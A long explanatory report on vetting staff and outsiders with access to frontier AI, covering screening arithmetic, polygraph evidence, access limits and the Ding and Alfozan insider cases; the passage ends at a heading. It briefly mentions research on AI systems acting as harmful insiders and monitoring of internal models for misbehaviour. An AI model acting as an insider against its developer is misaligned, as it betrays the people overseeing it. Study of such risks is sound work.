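# Vetting people who gain access to dangerous AI capabilities and training programmes

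## What vetting consists of and what it can detect

Vetting means checking a person's identity, record, ties and conduct to decide whether to grant or continue their access to something valuable or dangerous. Defence and intelligence agencies have long vetted people who handle state secrets. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same kind of decision about their staff and some outsiders, as do organisations that teach skills a student could use to cause harm.

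An insider is a person with authorised access who could misuse it, whether an employee, contractor, trainee or volunteer. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The wider sense suits vetting better, because whoever grants access has to decide before any betrayal. The paper is mainly about AI systems that might act as insiders, but it starts from what security practitioners have learned about human ones. Martin formerly headed CPNI, the British government's authority on protective security.

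### Who has access, and to what

Different people gain access to a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three: research, in which the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes (computing environments closed off from other systems); internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment to people and organisations outside the company. The early stages matter for vetting because the safeguards applied to public users may not yet be in place. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reported in October that, according to research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, laboratories have often run models internally without such safeguards. OpenAI wrote the following month that it now monitors its frontier models in most internal deployments, including all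 those in which the model uses tools. This monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model, and does not determine which employees should have access to it.

Some outsiders also get access to models before release. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the US government access up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. After release, a trusted access programme may give approved outside users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

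| Who | Access they may hold | What misuse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Code, research methods, unreleased models, sometimes model weights | Hand a model or the methods behind it to a rival or a state |
| Contractors | Part of what staff can reach, often through another employer | The same, by someone the developer knows less well |
| Outside testers | A model before its release, at times with safeguards off | Extract dangerous help, or leak the weaknesses they find |
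| Customers | Queries to a released model, or to a less restricted version | Get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or share the account |
| Trainees | Teaching, mentors, computing power, sometimes models | Carry skills and contacts to a hostile group |
| Volunteers | Shared code, training or operational details | Plant malicious code, or pass on names, places and methods |

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without its developer. A developer can close a customer's account the day it discovers abuse, but it cannot recall a copied file, and a teacher cannot take back a skill once a student has learned it. Organisations therefore sort permissions into access tiers based on what the holder could do or take, and may match their checks to the tier.

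### Checks before and after the decision to trust

Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures, typically pre-employment screening, come before the decision to trust someone. Screening normally covers identity documents, criminal records, and educational and work history, and may also check for large debts or known associations with hostile groups. In-trust measures apply once a person has access, such as a confidential channel for colleagues to raise concerns or software that detects unusual behaviour on a computer network. The third group, foundations, includes governance and workplace culture, on which the other measures depend. For example, a reporting channel is of little use if staff expect managers to ignore what they report.

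According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders became active after joining, and deliberate infiltration by someone with hostile plans is less common. Even a flawless check at entry would miss most known insiders, since there was nothing to find yet. However, this pattern is based only on insiders who were caught, and Martin and Mercer warn that organisations tend to underestimate covert activity. Continuous vetting tries to detect threats that develop after a person gains access, using automated record searches, required reports and reviews.

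### Four separate questions

Someone who vets an applicant has four things to find out, and a reassuring answer to one leaves the others open.

Identity proofing establishes that a person exists and is the one applying. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites North Korean operatives who obtained US information technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A stolen identity can also defeat later checks, because a search of criminal records may return accurate results about the victim of the theft rather than the applicant.

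Gekker and colleagues write that the commercial checks most technology companies use typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Such records contain what a court or an employer noticed and wrote down, so they cannot show an offence that went undetected or a first offence that has not yet happened.

Vetting can examine whether someone's outside affiliations create pressure on them. An outside affiliation is a job, company, funding source, government tie or group membership apart from the role for which the organisation is vetting them. Gekker and colleagues judge that commercial checks cannot identify financial vulnerability to blackmail, problematic contacts with foreign intelligence services or susceptibility to coercion. Investigators for US government clearances go further and ask about finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment and social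 media activity, and a false statement can in some cases have legal consequences beyond the loss of a job. Ties are ambiguous evidence, because a debt or a relative abroad may give a hostile state leverage over someone, but a great many people have one or the other and betray nobody.

Nationality also raises a legal question, separate from any suspicion about the person. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. An organisation's technology control plan sets out in writing who may access such technology and under what conditions. The deemed export rule does not depend on whether someone poses a threat, so it can restrict a harmless foreign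 person and does not restrict a disloyal citizen.

Only observation over time can show whether a person's conduct has changed, and the science behind such observation is limited. Martin and Mercer report that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of emerging insider risk, and that traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk. Gekker and colleagues nevertheless recommend fresh checks at intervals and whenever a person's access changes significantly. Holders of US clearances already undergo a form of repeated review.

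The case for deeper checks at AI companies rests mostly on expert judgement. *AI Security Priorities* consulted leaders and specialists, who ranked government-style background checks tenth among security priorities for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

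Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff, 5 of them malicious. The base rate, the share of the screened group who pose the threat, is then 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 4 of the 5 malicious insiders and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless staff. Those 250 are false positives. The security team ends up with a list of about 254 people, under 2% of whom are threats.

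The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of threats that the check catches and *f* the share of harmless people that it flags, then

share of threats among those flagged = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With a small *b*, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is also tiny.

A second check of the same quality, applied only to the people on the list, flags on average 3.2 of the 4 remaining insiders and about 12 of the 250 harmless staff, so roughly 20% of the people still on the list are threats. But the expected number of insiders missed rises from 1 to 1.8. After a third check, four in five people on the list would be threats, but almost half the insiders would have been missed. The organisation could instead act on anyone flagged by either of two checks, which would catch 4.8 of the 5 insiders on average but also put some 487 harmless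 people under suspicion.

These figures are illustrative and assume that the checks are independent, meaning that an error in the first does not make the same error more likely in the second. Real checks often share sources. If two investigators both flag an applicant over the same debt in the same credit file, the second check removes few false positives.

### The polygraph as a test case

The best-known worked example of this problem concerns the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. Its committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though it thought the polygraph could not achieve this in practice. A threshold set to catch 8 of the 10 spies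 also fails 1,598 loyal employees. A threshold set to protect loyal employees fails only 39 of them, but lets 8 of the 10 spies pass.

| Group and rule | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged | Threats among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff, 5 insiders, one check | 4 | 1 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Same staff, both of two checks must flag | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12 | 20% |
| Same staff, either of two checks may flag | 4.8 | 0.2 | 487 | 1% |
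| National Research Council: 10,000 employees, 10 spies, sensitive threshold | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Same employees, strict threshold | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

Both examples have a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The imaginary laboratory's check is better because it catches the same 80% while flagging 5% of harmless people instead of 16%. Even so, almost everyone it flags is harmless.

The rarity of spies limits screening more than the test's inaccuracy does. An appendix to the National Academies study gives the number of innocent people flagged for each deceptive person caught, using a threshold that catches half the deceivers. At an accuracy of 0.80 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the number is 232. Raising the accuracy to 0.90 lowers it to 70, while raising the base rate to 1 in 100 instead lowers it to 23. The same check is therefore much more useful after an incident, when access logs have narrowed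 the field to a handful of suspects, than as a routine screen of a whole workforce.

The National Research Council held that the same limits apply to any other procedure of similar accuracy, and added that nobody ever knows the true base rate in a screening programme. But the four questions differ in how accurately anyone can answer them. A careful examiner can establish whether a passport is forged, and a well-run identity check may flag very few honest people. It is harder to predict whether a debt or a foreign friendship will lead to betrayal, and the limits are most severe for predictions of that kind.

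The evidence on the polygraph was poor. All 57 studies that the committee used to estimate accuracy involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only one field study, itself flawed, directly addressed screening job applicants. Defenders have since claimed that the polygraph's most common form is at least 90% accurate. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the later research and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the committee's 2003 findings still stood.

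An organisation can do harm by misusing either result of such a test. The Central Intelligence Agency at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers concerned were in effect suspended, sometimes for years. The National Research Council advised agencies to treat a positive result only as a trigger for further investigation. Treating a pass as a clearance is also a mistake. Under the strict threshold, 8 of the 9,959 employees who pass are spies, or about 1 in 1,245, which is only slightly lower than the 1 in 1,000 before testing. The council's committee thought that Robert Hanssen, who spied inside the Federal Bureau of Investigation, could have taken such tests three times in 15 years and still have done considerable damage before detection.

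Screening may still have value, because people who believe in a test may confess or never apply. The committee accepted that the polygraph probably has some effect of this kind, though it found little scientific evidence on what produces deterrence. It noted that belief in the polygraph would produce the effect whether or not the test was accurate.

Screening fewer people reduces the total number of false positives, but an innocent person who is still tested is just as likely to fail. The US Energy Department narrowed its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

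### Why limiting access helps when vetting fails

An organisation that cannot reliably identify malicious insiders can still limit how many people have access to its most dangerous assets. Suppose that all 5,000 staff in the imaginary laboratory can copy the model weights. If the laboratory runs the single check and removes everyone it flags, one insider can still copy them. If it runs no check but cuts access to 200 people, the expected number of insiders with access is 0.2, assuming insiders are no more common among those 200 than among other staff. Checking the 200 as well reduces the expected number to 0.04 and flags about 10 harmless people, compared with 250 when all staff are checked.

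Limiting what each person can take works similarly. An insider who can query a model but not copy it can do damage only until someone closes the account. The National Research Council applied this reasoning to the US nuclear weapons laboratories, arguing that changes that make espionage harder to carry out and easier to detect reduce the harm done by every spy whom screening misses. Gekker and colleagues note that a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights made reducing the number of authorised people a priority, and they add that staff should see only what their role requires.

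Practice can be looser. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites unnamed people who said that anyone with permission to read OpenAI's code could also see the technical workings of many of its projects. No court has tested that account. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive access rules can slow research, put off talented recruits and leave a project dependent on one or two people. Even with limits in place, Martin and Mercer observe, employees tend to gather access as they move between roles, because nobody cancels their old permissions, and a determined insider can usually find a way round the controls. The 200 people on the laboratory's list may become 400 within a few years, and a malicious employee has more reason than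 most to try to be among them.

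## Linwei Ding at Google and undisclosed outside work

Linwei Ding was a software engineer who worked on the data centres where Google trains large AI models, and his job required access to the company's secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he copied confidential files about the data centres to a personal account while he looked for work, and later for investors, in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026, and he is appealing.

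The trade secrets in the case concerned chip designs and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, rather than model weights. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of Google's rules and Ding's movements, though it consists of allegations. The guilty verdict supports the theft charges but does not confirm every detail alleged. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), by a reporter who attended the trial, adds testimony from Google's security staff.

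### From hiring to the first uploads

Google hired Ding in 2019. He had a master's degree from a Californian university and had worked for the established chip design firms Marvell and Cadence. His employment agreement allowed him to use confidential information only for Google's benefit. It also barred outside work that "directly relates" to any business Google was in or planned to enter. He signed a code of conduct on his second day. Google required all staff to take security training when they joined and periodically afterwards.

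Ding's first known contact with a Chinese recruiter was in August 2020, more than a year after he started at Google. He sent a résumé in May 2021, and the recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, without much success. Looking for another job did not breach the agreement. The two men messaged each other on the Chinese app WeChat, and Google had no obvious way of seeing those messages.

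In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that needed a chief technology officer. He uploaded nearly 600 files to his personal account between May and July, including 129 on 21 May, which broke the rules on confidential information. Google's system for monitoring certain transfers out of its network logged the uploads, but nobody at Google noticed them. According to testimony reported by The Wire China, Ding's way of copying removed information, such as a document's author and original folder, that the monitoring software needed to raise an alert.

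The volume of activity also hid Ding's uploads. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. At that rate, if each of the 1,255 documents that prosecutors eventually counted was one event, his uploads made up about one event in 1.7 million over the period. A rule that wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 100,000 would produce 60 false alarms a day.

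Rongshu offered Ding the post in June 2022, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, and he accepted. The company planned to develop software to speed up machine learning on graphics chips, which was close to what he did at Google, so the ban on conflicting work applied. Google relied on him to disclose the post, and according to the US Department of Justice he never did.

### Travel and a company of his own

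Ding went to China on 29 October 2022 and stayed until 25 March 2023. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for anyone travelling to China and certain other countries. Its systems could therefore have detected his location if he logged in. It is not publicly clear whether he reported the trip, or whether he was working or on leave. Long visits to their country of birth are common among engineers in California, so Google could have inferred little from the trip alone.

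Ding also used the trip to raise money for Rongshu, joining meetings with potential investors from December. Investors were told that he owned 20% of the company, according to *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, the US Department of Justice's March 2024 release on the first indictment. Prosecutors later told the jury that he uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). He left Rongshu in late April 2023, and this series of uploads ended on 2 May.

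By 30 May Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, and had entered it for MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. The ban on conflicting work applied to Zhisuan even more plainly than to Rongshu. Again he did not tell Google. A search of company registers would not have found Zhisuan before October, when he incorporated it.

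In August Ding uploaded a product video from his work laptop to his personal account and shared it with anyone who had the link. Prosecutors said that the video showed technology built by Google. They also said that he set up a fake email account for a Google vice-president whom he had named as a referee, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to telephone that referee. Google's logs recorded the upload and the download, but the company worked out what had happened only later.

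On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The next day MiraclePlus published a summary that named him and described the computing platform he had built at Google. For the first time, anyone who read Chinese and looked for the conflict could find it. Around early December he applied to a Chinese government talent programme in Shanghai. Such programmes offer money and other support to researchers and engineers working abroad to bring their knowledge to China. These applications are private, so Google could have learned of his only from him or from somebody who had seen it.

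### The closed investigation and the tip

Google's monitoring did catch one of Ding's uploads, which he made on 2 December while in China. He uploaded more files to a second personal account, 66 by The Wire China's count. Some contained information about Google employees, which raised suspicion that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues.

A senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, called Ding by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in Beijing. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that he did not think Ding was in the office. Ding denied having or seeking another job. He signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed any non-public Google information, and Fuller closed the case. The earlier uploads, more than a thousand files, were still in Ding's other account.

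That same day an intern scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his Google building, as she had on 4 and 6 December, because he had asked her to make it look as though he was there. Google required employees to badge in and compared badge records with login locations. A mismatch was supposed to alert the security team, but the company failed to flag the one between Ding's badge and his laptop. The intern told the court that employees quite often scanned badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office in 2023. If so, many mismatches were harmless, and analysts may have had reason to discount them. An alert limited to foreign logins would have excluded most of these harmless cases, because an employee who stays at home in California does not log in from Beijing.

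Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on the 26th. His agreement forbade him to keep confidential material after leaving. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after declaring them destroyed. On 28 December Google's logs recorded him trying to open a large number of internal documents, including some he had no permission to view.

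A message from outside the company about the Beijing presentation finally alerted Google. The sender's identity is not known. Google suspended Ding's network access within an hour, then searched his past activity and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Camera footage revealed the badge scans. Google did not lock his laptop until the following morning, after he had entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from the laptop. The Federal Bureau of Investigation searched his home on 6 January 2024, a day before his flight.

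The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. This is accurate for the December 2023 files, but the much larger earlier theft was discovered through the tip.

### Why the published counts differ

Reports of the case give several totals for what Ding took. The totals are compatible, since some count files and others count pages, and "more than 500" is also true of a larger number. The highest comes from a hearing after the trial, which Courthouse News covered in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

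| Count | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files uploaded by May 2023 | First indictment, March 2024 (US Department of Justice) |
| More than 1,000 files | The same uploads | Superseding indictment, February 2025 (US Department of Justice) |
| More than 2,000 pages | Pages containing trade secrets | Release on the verdict, January 2026 (US Department of Justice) |
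| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything uploaded in 2022 and 2023 | The government's total, reported after the trial (Courthouse News) |

Prosecutors claimed trade secret protection for only 105 of the documents. The press has used the figure of 500 the longest, and Mint still cited it when reporting Ding's sentence.

### The verdict and what remains of it

On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on fourteen counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both sets of counts covered the same seven categories of secrets. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one.

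Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August for lack of evidence on that point. Prosecutors had based the theft on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December 2023. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that by those months Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", but that nothing at trial indicated that his colleagues in China had government ties. Prosecutors tried to connect the two periods through the December 2023 download, but Chhabria answered that they had never presented it to the jury as a theft.

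The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, as NDTV Profit reported, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit reported a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported $2,500. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison, and the defence for three months of home confinement.

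In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported at the same time that he was appealing his conviction. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the documents to anyone.

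### Whether screening at hire would have stopped him

Nothing in the public record suggests that vetting Ding when Google hired him in 2019 would have revealed a problem. His known contacts with Chinese employers began in 2020, and his first known affiliation, with Rongshu, began in June 2022, about three years after he joined. A check of his identity, degrees and past jobs in 2019 would apparently have confirmed what he had told Google. A government-style investigation would have looked further into his foreign contacts and might have found something that never came out at trial. More probably, it would have recorded only that he was born and educated in China, which is ambiguous evidence at best. Even a rule based on nationality, such as the deemed export rule, would have stopped covering him in 2021, when he became a lawful permanent resident.

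The case fits Martin and Mercer's observation that most known insiders become active after joining. But it is only one case, and records of insider theft don't include people whom screening turned away.

Tighter access limits might have reduced what Ding could take. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors maintained that Google restricted the secrets to staff whose duties related to them. The jury convicted Ding, so it accepted that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, but the verdict does not establish how many people could read them. Ding worked on these systems, so even a strict rule would have left him with access to much of the material.

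Google had a better opportunity to catch Ding on 8 December 2023. By then it had a named suspect who had just moved files to a personal account, and logs that went back to the first upload. Searching one person's history takes far less work than reviewing six million events a day, and a search of that kind exposed him three weeks later. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That criticism is harsh for 2022, when Ding's uploads were a tiny part of Google's traffic, but easier to defend for the investigation that Google closed after one call. Searching his history that day could not have undone the earlier uploads, but it might have led Google to cut off his access before the last download, and the FBI would have had weeks rather than a day to act.

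### The limits of asking people to declare outside work

Employers commonly rely on staff to report other jobs and businesses. The clauses of Google's agreement that prosecutors cited forbade conflicting work but did not include a general duty to declare outside interests. Under such a duty, Ding would have had to either declare his other work or lie about it sooner. There is little reason to think he would have told the truth, since he denied having another job when an investigator asked him.

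Even an honest declaration would have come too late to prevent the first batch of uploads. Ding had no outside post to declare until he received Rongshu's offer, about three weeks after the first upload. A truthful report in June 2022 could have prompted Google to examine his recent transfers and prevented most of the later ones.

Employees also have to judge for themselves what conflicts with their employer's business, and at a company as broad as Google almost any technology start-up might. Ding told the FBI that he had taken notes only for his career, and when an agent asked whether Google could see his company as a competitor, he said he had not thought of it like that. Chhabria kept the interview out of the trial because the agents had not read Ding his rights. Ding's answer is self-serving, and in August 2022 he had written to Rongshu's chairman that Google's documents were subject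 to confidentiality requirements. But such an answer is easier to give when the rule is vague than when staff have clear examples of what they must report.

Declarations let honest employees get advice before a conflict grows, and a false answer gives the employer grounds to act without first proving theft. They are more useful when somebody checks them. For Ding, a search of Chinese-language sources on 8 December could have turned up the MiraclePlus summary, which had been public for 13 days. The same search a year earlier would probably have found nothing, since his role at Rongshu was known mainly to the company and the investors it approached. Repeating such searches for every employee would be expensive and would turn up many harmless side projects. Ding's lawyers told the jury that planning a company while still employed was common in Silicon Valley. An employer could limit the searches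 to staff with access to its most sensitive designs and anyone monitoring has already flagged.

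## The recording device found at OpenAI

Federal prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, hid an audio recorder in a room where the company's executives met. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, and no jury has heard the evidence. Prosecutors have described his contacts with Saudi officials at length but have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. Logs like those that recorded Linwei Ding copying files at Google do not capture conversations in a meeting room.

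### The device and the recordings

OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded it had been there since about 28 September. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials and business partners. Only executives and their assistants could book it, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter.

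The room had no camera in late September, so no footage shows anyone installing the recorder. According to an FBI agent's affidavit cited in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), a camera placed in the room after the discovery allegedly filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second circuit board of the same make. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) says the 5 October footage shows him planting the device, but this conflicts with the complaint, because staff had removed the recorder from its hiding place days earlier.

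At first prosecutors could not show that the recorder had captured anything. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. The charge in the complaint did not depend on a recording, because it also covers attempts to intercept a conversation.

In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of conversations held at OpenAI throughout September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). The headline presents the charge as fact, but it has not been proven. Prosecutors also allege that he kept AI-generated transcripts, sorted the recordings by date and subject, and uploaded some to Dropbox. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said one of his devices held 540 recordings, according to The Times of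 Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

The claim that the recordings run to more than 160 hours has weaker support. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report relaying the Financial Times, attributes the figure to prosecutors. Tom's Hardware, which relayed Bloomberg's report on the prosecutors' filing, gave only the number of files. If the figure is right, the recorder cannot have produced all 160 hours between 28 and 30 September. Either somebody had placed it or another device earlier in the month, or some of the files came from elsewhere. An earlier placement would mean that recording went on for weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

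### The charge and his release

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October because he saw a "significant" risk of flight, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had promised in writing to pay any bail the court set and to refuse Alfozan travel documents. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reported that the promise did not persuade Tse, who thought Alfozan might have access to far more than the $1 million under discussion.

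The indictment of 27 October contained only the interception charge. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese report that relays the Wall Street Journal. Later that month prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

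District Judge Vince Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's case, doubted whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). On 24 November Tse agreed to release him. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. At the same hearing the prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The two statements are compatible, because a charge of trade secret theft requires prosecutors to prove not only that he had secret material but also that he meant someone other than OpenAI to profit from it.

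Alfozan had to pay half of his $1 million bond, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear an electronic monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in northern California. He may not contact OpenAI's employees or see company information beyond what his defence requires, according to ABC Color's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026).

Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to abandon the United States. His lawyer answered that he was complying fully with the conditions and was not a flight risk, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The court was due to hear the request on 3 December. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January,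 though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### The defence's account

Alfozan's lawyers portray him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3. The hardware is consistent with that, since the board is a hobbyist's part that sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. But a cheap part can also serve a serious purpose, and curiosity about electronics does not readily explain why he would hide a recorder in the executives' meeting room or catalogue what it picked up, as alleged.

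They also reject the suggestion that he was working for Saudi Arabia. In a court filing, they said he had no special or covert ties to its government. One of them, William Pernik, noted that the charge was brought under a recording law, not for acting as a foreign agent, and urged people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality.

At trial, a jury could convict Alfozan of intercepting conversations without deciding why he did it or whether he meant the recordings for anyone else. An acquittal would not necessarily settle whether his Saudi contacts should have worried his employer.

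### What OpenAI could see before it found the recorder

Prosecutors describe several warning signs from the months before Alfozan's arrest. Some were in OpenAI's records, and others were on private phones and accounts. The table sorts them by who could have seen them in time.

| Alleged sign | When | Who could see it before 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to an internal tool about meeting rooms | Mid-August | OpenAI, in its own records |
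| Questions to an internal tool about meetings with Saudi bodies | Around a visit on 9 September | OpenAI, in its own records |
| Presence near the executive room | Ten days in September | OpenAI, on its office cameras |
| Two months of parental leave | Due to start in October | OpenAI, if he had already arranged it |
| Messages with a member of the Saudi royal family | 2025 to 5 October 2026 | The two people writing, until investigators obtained the messages |
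| Chatbot questions about building a recorder | 24 to 30 September | The account's users and the chatbot's provider, until investigators obtained the records |
| One-way tickets to Saudi Arabia | For travel on 12 October | The family, the airline and whoever paid, until investigators obtained the booking |
| Recordings and transcripts on his own computer | September | Alfozan, until investigators searched the computer |

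US employers may generally review what staff do on company systems and film shared parts of an office, particularly if they have told staff to expect it. They have much less power over private accounts, and California restricts them from asking staff for access unless the accounts are relevant to a misconduct investigation. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had nothing to investigate before 30 September. FBI agents also need evidence before they can get a judge's warrant to search a home, phone or computer.

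The internal searches were the earliest sign on OpenAI's own systems. About six weeks before the chatbot questions, Alfozan allegedly asked a company productivity tool which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Prosecutors say he also repeatedly asked Codex, another name given for OpenAI's internal tool, about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he allegedly searched for internal messages about the meeting.

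Each search has a possible innocent explanation. Employees often look for rooms. Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee and knew people at the ministry, so he might have been curious about its visit. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by Antena 3, the minister travelled to San Francisco that month and attended a round table that Alfozan hosted. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the questions about meeting rooms had triggered an alert before staff found the recorder, but the company had not answered when her article appeared.

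Office cameras recorded Alfozan near the executive room on ten days in September. On the 28th, when prosecutors believe the recorder was installed, he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. But most camera footage goes unwatched, and a colleague walking past would have had little reason to question an engineer in his own office.

OpenAI had no ordinary way of learning about Alfozan's alleged contact with a Saudi royal. Prosecutors say an unnamed member of the royal family messaged him on WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026, urging him to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative. He allegedly agreed but said he would not leave until his stock vested. OpenAI had granted him $2.2 million in equity when he joined, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Discussing a job elsewhere while waiting for shares to vest is common in Silicon Valley. The alleged recordings,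 which OpenAI also did not know about, make the messages look more serious.

The travel plans are ambiguous too. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October with his wife and infant son, and was due to start parental leave that month. His lawyers say he had booked the trip in advance. A new father visiting family may well leave the return date open. Prosecutors also stress that his wife and son left the day after his arrest on tickets bought by a Saudi military official. The defence replies that the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. OpenAI could not have used their departure as a warning sign, since it came after the arrest.

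Investigators traced the questions about building a recorder to a chatbot account in his wife's name, which shared identifiers and internet addresses with his own. The complaint does not charge her. Gioino noted that the chatbot's maker was unknown. If it was OpenAI, the company already held the conversations. But searching customers' private chats to police its own staff would be far more intrusive than reading the logs of a workplace tool.

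### Whether combining the signs would have helped

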